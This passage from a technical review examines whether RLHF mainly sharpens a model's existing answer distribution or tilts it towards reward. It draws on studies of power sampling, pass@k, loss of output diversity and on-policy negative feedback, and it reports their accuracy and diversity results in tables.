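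Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers. Compared with greedy decoding of the original model, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12% on logic questions and by 2% on school mathematics. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 9% on MATH, with wide variation between runs. These are relative gains, and they are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

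All of the models had already been post-trained, so the experiments measure what sharpening can add after post-training. They show that a model's probabilities contain usable information about correctness, but not that RLHF works by exploiting it.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proposed sharpening a model without training it, by drawing whole answers in proportion to π<sup>α</sup>. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, and that ten equally likely explanations can follow "Yes" but only one can follow "No". Squaring the probabilities of the first token raises "Yes" to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead raises "No" to 82%, because each complete "Yes" answer had a probability of only 6%, compared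 with 40% for the single "No" answer.

Nobody can calculate π<sup>α</sup> exactly for real answers, because that requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites a block of the answer and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are. With enough rewrites, the results would follow π<sup>α</sup>. The method improved reasoning without any reward, which suggested that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might also mostly sharpen the model's distribution.

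Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that such methods raise scores but dispute the reason. The probabilities of two versions of a block can differ so much that the sampler just moves towards more likely text, whatever the value of α. A faster method called Power-SMC keeps many partial answers at once and copies the ones with the most weight. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial answers, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the answers came from only six openings, which means the sampler was not drawing from π<sup>α</sup>.

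They compared Power-SMC with a much simpler method that writes 16 answers in parallel at a low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely answers and copies them. They also trained models to match π<sup>α</sup> directly, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. The table gives accuracy with α = 4 on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems.

| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B base | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Phi-3.5 Mini Instruct |
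|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Copying the most likely partial answers | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training towards π<sup>α</sup> | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The simple method came within a point of Power-SMC on all three models, which supports Talwar and colleagues' view that the benefit comes from selecting likely text. But training towards π<sup>α</sup> gave the best result on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It also raised that model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 35.9% to 41.0%, while Power-SMC left that score unchanged. Matching the sharpened distribution more closely can therefore help some models, even if it isn't what made the earlier methods work.

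Power-SMC brought the base model within three points of the Instruct version's ordinary score, and lowering the temperature alone accounted for most of that gain. Comparing a chatbot with a base model sampled at random can therefore greatly exaggerate how much the model learned in post-training, though the similar scores don't prove that Qwen's post-training worked by sharpening.

### Four objectives in one training framework

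Talwar and colleagues did not compare sharpening with training on an outside reward, but Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) did in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. They used the same reinforcement learning procedure for both, starting from the usual RLHF objective and varying its reward and KL penalty. In the table, π is the model before training and *r* is 1 for a correct final answer.

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty | Ideal result |
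|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | *r* | None | The answers with the highest reward |
| Tilted sampling | *r* | For moving away from π<sup>α</sup> | Proportional to π<sup>α</sup> exp(*r*/β) |
| Distribution sharpening | log π | None | The model's single most likely answer |
| Tempered sampling | None | For moving away from π<sup>α</sup> | Proportional to π<sup>α</sup> |

When α = 1, tilted sampling is the RLHF objective with an answer key in place of the reward model. Larger values of α also sharpen the model's distribution.

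The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. They also tried power sampling and beam search, neither of which needs training. Beam search extends several likely partial answers at once. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 at the end of training and at a checkpoint chosen by early stopping.

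| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 3B, end | Qwen2.5 3B, early stop | Llama 3.2 3B, end | Llama 3.2 3B, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | – | 38.2% | – |
| Beam search, no training | 69.2% | – | 44.8% | – |
| Power sampling, α = 4, no training | 65.8% | – | 46.3% | – |
| Distribution sharpening | 19.6% | 63.5% | 1.9% | 40.9% |
| Tempered sampling, α = 2 | 61.3% | 63.1% | 17.6% | 44.6% |
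| Tempered sampling, α = 4 | 19.8% | 63.4% | 9.2% | 39.9% |
| Task reward | 66.9% | 66.8% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Tilted sampling, α = 1, β = 0.0001 | 66.9% | 66.0% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| Tilted sampling, α = 4, β = 0.01 | 19.4% | 63.5% | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| Tilted sampling, α = 4, β = 0.0001 | 65.6% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Training on the task reward was stable and raised both models' scores, whereas distribution sharpening helped at first and then ruined both models. The tilted runs with α = 4 show how much the reward matters. At β = 0.01 the pull towards π<sup>α</sup> was strong enough to reduce Qwen's score to 19.4%, but at β = 0.0001 the reward dominated and the score held at 65.6%.

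The results without training are more favourable to sharpening. On Qwen, beam search beat every trained model in the table, so on this test searching for likely text improved the score at least as much as training on the task reward. On Llama, training on the task reward beat the best sharpening method by about five points. On Minerva, another mathematics test, power sampling with Qwen scored 30.7%, compared with 27.2% for training on the task reward.

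The gap was wider on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues trained a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for 1,000 steps and tested it on recent mathematics competitions. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was 29.5% before training and 30.0% with beam search. Training with early stopping raised accuracy to 35.4% with distribution sharpening and 43.4% with the task reward. The exact figures are uncertain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, but the task reward also did better than distribution sharpening on AIME 2025, though by only half a point, and on a third competition.

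Power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on these competitions, scoring at most 28.1% on AIME 2024, but there is reason to doubt that result. With α = 1, power sampling should reproduce the original model, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024 when the original model scored 29.5%, and 47.7% on MATH-500 when Qwen2.5 3B scored 58.3%. Something in the implementation or its settings evidently lowered accuracy, so power sampling can probably do better than these results show. This doesn't affect the comparison between distribution sharpening and the task reward, because both used the same training procedure and were tested with ordinary sampling.

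### Why sharpened answers get shorter

The drop from 58.3% to 19.6% follows from how a language model assigns probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which is at most 1, so adding tokens can only lower it. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 1 in a million, more than 1,000 times as high.

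Ordinary sampling still produces mostly long solutions because there are so many of them that their combined probability exceeds that of the short answers. Sharpening depends on the probability of each individual answer, so the number of long solutions matters less. Squaring the probabilities in the example turns a ratio of more than 1,000 into one of nearly 2 million. A model trained far enough on this objective stops working through problems and gives short, usually wrong answers.

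Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model always write to a fixed length and calculating the reward over the whole text, so that ending the text early brought no advantage. With this change, Qwen2.5 3B scored 60.0% after distribution sharpening instead of 19.6%. Training was still optimizing the objective in the variable-length runs, since the self-reward kept rising while accuracy on the problems fell. Early stopping and limited search help because they keep the model from reaching the optimum of that objective.

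The same problem appears in the other two studies. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen's base model towards π<sup>α</sup>, it collapsed into very short answers. The samplers avoided this because they never got close to π<sup>α</sup>. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most likely of many answers could worsen GPT-3.5's performance on school mathematics, because this favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

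RLHF usually makes answers longer, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. Longer answers have lower probability, so sharpening the distribution over whole answers can't explain this growth, and the reward must have more than offset the effect. A version of sharpening that averages probability over tokens isn't biased towards short answers, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

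Best-of-n can be used to test an outside reward without changing the model. In the three-answer example, drawing five answers and letting the judge choose gives answer C 67% of the time, about as often as tilting does. The judge can only select an answer the model has produced, so best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n.

OpenAI tried both methods in 2021 with WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* reports that reinforcement learning gave lacklustre results compared with best-of-n. This is evidence for reweighting by reward, because best-of-n only selects among an unchanged model's answers, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.

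Losing to best-of-n is weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, because a badly tuned run would also lose, even if a better one could go further. Best-of-n also has to generate n answers for every one it returns, while a trained policy needs only one. Lambert thinks that preferences had less to contribute in WebGPT than in open dialogue, where people care more about style. His post also lists new base capabilities among the things that RLHF does not add, but this is his view of current practice, and he reports no experiment.

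### Creating an ability or making it reliable

The broader dispute is about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Much of it concerns *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests the models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small values of *k*, but the base models caught up as *k* grew.

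Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them in one attempt and 99% within 100 attempts. After training, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. Training has made the model far more useful when it gets one attempt, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

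Mittal and colleagues' figures fit this account on the easier test. Training Qwen2.5 3B on the task reward raised its single-attempt score on MATH-500 by almost nine points, but raised its pass@16 only from 87.5% to 87.9%. On AIME 2024, however, the stronger model's pass@16 rose from 45.6% to 66.7%. It may have learned to solve new problems, or solutions it once found in fewer than one attempt in 16 may have become more common.

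A rise in pass@k is poor evidence that training has created an ability, because sharpening can raise it too. With early stopping, distribution sharpening raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 to 60.0% without using an answer key. Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised pass@k on MATH-500 at large values of *k*. Pass@k is also less reliable at high values of *k* when researchers check only the final answer, because a model with enough attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

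Clay and colleagues tested how the starting model affects reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a single AIME problem. They made one version of the model more likely to give the correct solution and another much less likely, then applied reinforcement learning to both versions and the original. They used a sparse reward that depended only on the final answer and a dense reward that also gave credit for reaching any of five useful steps, as judged by another language model.

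| Correct answers in 128 attempts | Made less likely | Unmodified | Made more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 3.9% | 26.6% |
| After training with the sparse reward | 0% | 10.2% | 85.9% |
| After training with the dense reward | 0% | 92.2% | 86.7% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough dense reward can teach behaviours that a model almost never produces, but the table supports only the narrower claim that the dense reward made a rare success reliable where the sparse reward largely failed. The unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts, so 128 attempts would almost certainly include a solution. The version that started at 0% stayed there, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, which suggests that it had relearned some of the steps. The researchers trained and tested on the same problem, so the scores don't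 show whether the model could solve others.

Clay and colleagues also studied random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Earlier work had found that such rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics, and they reproduced this result by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts. They explain the improvement as a form of sharpening. The model produces its likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most reward by chance, and training makes them even more common.

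Sharpening helps only if the model's likely answers are good. Training an SFT version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its score on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Training Qwen on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead of the mathematics prompts nearly eliminated its gain on one mathematics test and lowered its score on another. At least some improvements from reinforcement learning can therefore come from sharpening, but uninformative rewards do not reliably produce them.

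Li and Liu propose settling the argument over new abilities by asking what a model could already reach. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so "possible" is too weak a test. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within that support more reliable, while creation enlarges it. They distinguish four cases:

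- The model already produces the behaviour often, and training stabilises it.
- The behaviour is rare, but repeated sampling would find it. A reward can make it common, and the sudden rise in scores is easy to mistake for a new ability.
- Ordinary sampling can't reliably reach the behaviour, because it depends on a chain of unlikely steps. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may bring it within reach.
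- The model has no usable route to the behaviour and needs new information or a different kind of training.

By this standard, most of the gains in Mittal's MATH-500 experiment are elicitation. Solving the AIME problem also counts as a rare behaviour that repeated sampling would find in Clay's unmodified model, even though Clay's training used a dense reward, a kind of help Li and Liu associate with creating an ability. However, the boundary depends on the number of attempts. The unmodified model would have had about a 47% chance of solving the problem in 16 attempts and about a 99% chance in 128. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no single measure, so a claim that training created an ability means little without the number of attempts allowed.

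This proposal also changes how researchers should compare SFT with RLHF. SFT can create a new ability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit an ability the model already has. If a reward model finds rare successes among a model's answers, a fair test would compare reinforcement learning with SFT on those same successes. InstructGPT's SFT model doesn't provide that comparison because it learned from human demonstrations.

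### From mathematics to chat

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with verifiable rewards or from tests with an answer key, and most of it concerns mathematics. Except for WebGPT, it can't show directly why people prefer a chatbot's advice or explanations.

The same algebra applies here, because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Li and Liu think many instruction-following, formatting and style behaviours are among those a model already produces often. That fits the results from URIAL, where a prompt alone made base models answer much like assistants.

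The size of the benefit from reward is less likely to carry over. Mittal and colleagues did well with little or no KL penalty because their reward was an answer key. InstructGPT needed the penalty because its reward model only approximated what people wanted. Sharpening may transfer badly too. A majority vote requires countable final answers, which requests for advice rarely have. If a good reply can take thousands of forms, the single most likely text may be short and generic.

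InstructGPT provides some evidence that RLHF does more than sharpen. Web text often repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so sharpening would probably make many of them more likely in the model's answers. Yet the TruthfulQA score was much higher after RLHF than after SFT. Sharpening could still explain part of the rise if a true answer was already the SFT model's single most likely response to some questions, and nobody appears to have tested this by sharpening that model. But together with the longer answers in Singhal's experiments, the result makes reward tilting a better explanation than pure sharpening for the step from SFT to RLHF.

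## Why answers become less varied

If RLHF helps by moving probability onto a few good answers, a chatbot should repeat itself more when asked the same question many times. Sharpening has this effect whenever some answers are likelier than others, but reward tilting has it only if the tilt is strong enough. Take again a reference model that gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and suppose they score 0, 1 and 2. Two draws from this model match 46% of the time. After tilting with β = 1, they match only 34% of the time, because tilting has made the probabilities more even. With β = 0.5, they match 51% of the time. Since RLHF won't necessarily make answers less varied, researchers have had to measure whether it does.

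### RLHF against SFT on the same summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a comparison that isolates RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied PPO to the resulting SFT model with β = 0.05, using a reward model trained on comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They also tried best-of-16 on the SFT model with the same reward model, which helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on it.

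To measure variety, the researchers generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct short sequences of words, measured how far apart the summaries were in meaning, and used another model to check how often summaries contradicted or implied one another. On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's. The third measure showed no meaningful difference.

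Kirk and colleagues then compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, but the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's on the first two measures. So selecting high-scoring summaries doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike, and something about the reinforcement learning probably does.

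The less varied model also did better when GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference answers. Best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike anything in the training data. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, and almost all of that drop may be because people agree less about the news summaries.

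Kirk and colleagues repeated the comparison on instruction-following, using models another group had released, and RLHF came first, ahead of best-of-16 and SFT. On a moderately unfamiliar set of instructions, both reward-based methods' win rates against SFT rose by about 3.5%. On instructions with several steps that built on each other, the RLHF model performed much better than the others. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be why users like RLHF models, since real requests often differ from the training prompts.

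They found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because the measures suit short texts, so the clear evidence is about summaries, not chat. They also found that raising the KL penalty made summaries of the same post *less* varied, although in theory a heavier penalty should eventually return the policy to the SFT model and its variety.

Training itself may also narrow a model more than the ideal solution would. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a model simply maximises average reward. If *p* is an answer's probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average, then for answers *i* and *j*

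$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

When two answers are equally good and both better than average, the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. The optimal RLHF policy, by contrast, keeps two equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. This growing lead could explain some of the narrowing under a weak penalty, but it doesn't explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety further. The experiments in that paper also used grids, puzzles and molecules instead of conversation.

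### Several answers gathered into one

Answers can become more alike without losing information. Lake and colleagues, who tried to imitate chat models by prompting, also studied what is missing from the chat model's answers. They drew five answers per question and scored each pair's similarity by shared word stems, as in their prompting experiments.

| | Similarity, ConflictingQA | Average words | Similarity, LIMA questions | Average words |
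|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question only | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 7B with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

Long answers tend to share more common words, which could explain some of the rise from 0.17 to 0.36. Length can't be the whole reason, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were short and even more alike.

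To look for lost content, the researchers compared each chat answer with five answers from the base model. They measured coverage by the share of word stems in common and by having GPT-4 rate how much of the base model's answer the chat answer already contained, from 1 (the base answer is entirely new information) to 5 (it is redundant). GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was.

Base model answers with a lot of content missing from the chat model's answer were mostly unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of data in a computer format. The chat model's answer usually covered the content of the helpful base answers, and a single chat answer could include useful points that the base model made only across several attempts.

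When GPT-4 sorted the answers to ConflictingQA's yes-or-no questions, most of the base model's answers gave either a yes or a no, while the chat model's presented both sides much more often. The chat model was also more consistent from one attempt to the next. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, where one answer presents the range of reasonable views.

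This is a good argument against treating every drop in variety as a loss, but it depends on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. If GPT-4 favors full, balanced answers, it may give a lower rating to a base model's answer that defends one unusual view well. Presenting both sides also doesn't always improve an answer, as with the ConflictingQA question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

The argument also applies only when one response can hold several answers. A model can list five ways to manage your time, but if you ask for a short story, it can't give you five. Summaries have limited room too, so combining several answers into one is a less convincing explanation of what Kirk and colleagues found. And since Lake and colleagues compared a base model with a chat model, their results don't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

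### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The RLHF objective can turn a modest preference into an overwhelming one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show this for two answers, *y* and *y′*, when a share *p* of people prefer *y*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward model gives *y* a score advantage of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The optimal policy multiplies the odds of *y* by the exponential of that advantage divided by β, so

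$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the odds after training depend only on *p* and β:

| β | People split 80/20 | People split 55/45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.02 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | about 23,000 to 1 |

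With β = 1, the policy reproduces the split among people. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and at those settings the minority's answer can almost disappear. If people slightly preferred one of two near-synonyms, the other would almost disappear too. These odds apply at the optimum, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

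Whether this amplification does harm depends on why the minority disagreed. If 20% of labellers misread the question, it acts like a majority vote and removes their errors, which may be part of how RLHF gets reliable behaviour from unreliable labels, such as InstructGPT's. But if the 20% wanted a different answer, such as one supporting another policy on income inequality, the model will almost never give it. A reward model trained only on pairwise choices can't distinguish these two cases.

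Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs. It equals the policy's cross-entropy with the reference model, which keeps answers plausible, minus the policy's own entropy, which rewards variety. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight β. If entropy has its own weight η, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\eta}\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

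Setting η = β gives the usual solution. A larger η flattens the distribution, and η = 1 again weights the preferences proportionally.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO and with a version of DPO that used the separate weight. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Making η twice as large as β produced more varied stories. Raising the sampling temperature also did, but it soon filled the text with fragments that weren't words. This is evidence that the objective, not just the data, affects variety, although it is hard to reconcile with Kirk and colleagues' result, where a larger β reduced variety.

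### Judges who prefer familiar text

The second mechanism starts with the labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, and λ measures the bias towards typical text. The reference model's log-probability approximates how typical an answer is. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt.

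In the optimal policy, each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β). The bias contributes exp(λ log π<sub>ref</sub>/β), which is just π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power λ/β. The last term cancels, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If λ is positive, then α is greater than 1, and RLHF sharpens the model's distribution as well as tilting it toward answers with higher reward. A better reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the bias is in the human choices it learns to predict. The effect matters most when many answers are equally good, as with jokes, because typicality then determines which ones the model favors.

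The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* examines 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model, was more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of λ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

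The researchers also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. This bias was generally weakest on the Reddit summaries, at 52% to 56%. Kirk and colleagues' reward model learned from the same collection of summary comparisons, so typicality may not explain much of the narrowing they saw.

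However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of λ measures something people are right to want.

A larger problem is that the estimate of λ can't be put directly into the formula. The researchers estimated λ from the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Without an adjustment for this, λ = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give α = 6.7, which would be a drastic effect. For answers that are all 200 tokens long, the equivalent weight is 0.57/200, so α is only about 1.03, or about 1.14 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The evidence supports a bias towards typical text, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to cause most of the narrowing.

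Whatever the cause, training makes one answer the default but leaves much of the variety in the model. When asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee, an aligned model may tell the same one every time. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers along with their probabilities. Across several models, this raised the average variety of jokes from 30.0 to 62.5 out of 100, although asking for five jokes without probabilities already raised it to 58.8. For poems, the scores were 11.4 for a direct request, 18.3 for a list without probabilities and 21.9 for a list with them, and a model acting as judge rated the quality about the same.

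### The stage at which variety falls

Earlier studies traced the loss of variety to different parts of post-training, including SFT on reasoning tasks and DPO on stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) suggests that which part is responsible depends partly on the training data. The study used checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which has several post-trained versions built on one base model.

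The Think version was trained in SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct version used more varied sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, removed any written-out reasoning, and measured the average difference in meaning between the final answers.

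| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of the decline in the variety of Think's answers came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced variety much more in Instruct, which had more left after SFT. The two versions ended up with similar levels of variety.

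Instruct's SFT stage began from Think's SFT model, not the base model, so the 38% in the Instruct row is a net figure after two rounds of SFT. The second round, on broader data, restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. The versions also used different DPO data, so SFT data may not explain the whole difference between them.

When the researchers made Think answer without reasoning first, its accuracy fell, by 32% on geometry problems for instance, but its answers generally became no more varied. The narrowing is therefore not confined to the way Think writes out its reasoning.

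Whether answers become more or less varied can depend on the measure. Think's answers to story prompts became more varied in wording (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied in meaning (the score fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls only because mistakes disappear, the correct answers should stay as varied as before. Less than 10% of the drop remained among correct answers on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with strict formatting rules. They conclude that Lake and colleagues' quality-control explanation is right for some tasks and wrong for others. This conclusion is fair for tasks with an answer key, but the experiment doesn't test Lake's claim about open questions, where one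 long answer can cover several short ones.

Fine-tuned models can also give answers that are too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how similar two independent answers to the same prompt tend to be, for models and for people, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more. Four small instruction-tuned models had ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 on programming problems. On survey questions, three of the four had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9.

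Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards 1 from both directions. This makes sense because SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and a model that did so perfectly would be as varied as the people who wrote them. Slocum's formula shows that the ideal policy under RLHF, however, can be far more uniform than the people whose preferences it learned from, and collecting more preferences doesn't change that. SFT can still narrow a model severely if its examples are narrow, as Think's appear to have been.

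### Improvement and narrowing are separable

SFT alone can remove most of a model's variety, so repetitive answers from a finished chatbot are poor evidence about RLHF. Comparing the model with its own SFT checkpoint separates the effect of RLHF from that of SFT, but finding that RLHF narrowed the answers does little to show which explanation of RLHF is right, because most of them predict some narrowing. Answers would become more alike whether the model converged on one format, on one character's way of answering, or on whatever impresses the judges.

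Narrowing is also distinct from improvement. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation test, best-of-16 beat RLHF without making summaries of different posts more alike, so the improvement didn't come from that kind of sameness, at least. Narrowing and improvement are more closely connected in the Olmo results. On school mathematics, the base model and the post-trained versions all solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, but Think was right on 93% of single attempts and the base model on 56%. Here narrowing looks like a gain in reliability. RL-Zero kept its variety, but it scored only 50% to 61% on the same test, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

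Concentrating on fewer answers helps only if the model settles on the right one. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers made every Olmo model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was testing. To learn whether RLHF sharpens or tilts, researchers would need to look at which answers survive training. They could record each answer's probability under the SFT model and its score from the reward model, then see which better predicts the trained model's answers. If rare but high-scoring answers become dominant, the reward caused the change. If, among answers with equal scores, those that were already common become dominant, that points to sharpening or to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe.

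## Learning from the model's own answers and mistakes

In online reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, a model learns from answers it has written itself, the bad ones as well as the good.

Three arguments use this difference to explain the success of RLHF. The first is that feedback works better than imitation because it also makes bad answers less likely. The second is that training on a model's fresh answers corrects its current mistakes rather than those another model made earlier. The third is that imitating answers that contain facts a model lacks may teach it to make things up, while rewards could teach it to answer only when it has the relevant facts.

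### Making bad answers less likely

SFT raises the probability of every example answer but doesn't show the model what to avoid. Drawing on learning theory, Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a careless or hostile teacher who picks all the examples can leave a student with the wrong rule by leaving out the cases that would expose it. A student who can try out answers and ask whether they are right can't be misled this way, provided the teacher replies truthfully. RLHF only partly meets that condition because labellers often approve wrong answers they can't check.

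Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two training losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{examples}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The advantage *A* is an answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training makes better answers, which have a positive advantage, more likely and worse answers, which have a negative advantage, less likely. The losses differ in this use of negative feedback and in where the answers come from, so an experiment has to separate the effects of these two differences.

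Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of negative feedback in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by comparing two ways of training on the same fixed preference pairs. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one, while ordinary SFT trains only on the preferred answers. They tested both methods on two open models, Pythia 1.4B and Mistral 7B, and used a separate reward model instead of human judges to score the answers. DPO improved the answers more than SFT did with both models.

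SFT on the preferred answers also made the *rejected* answers more likely. Two answers to the same prompt share a lot of text, so training on one tends to raise the probability of both. DPO widened the gap between them. With Pythia, both answers became less likely, and the probability went to answers outside the dataset. With Mistral, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues think the results differed because Mistral is larger and the answers in its training pairs were less alike.

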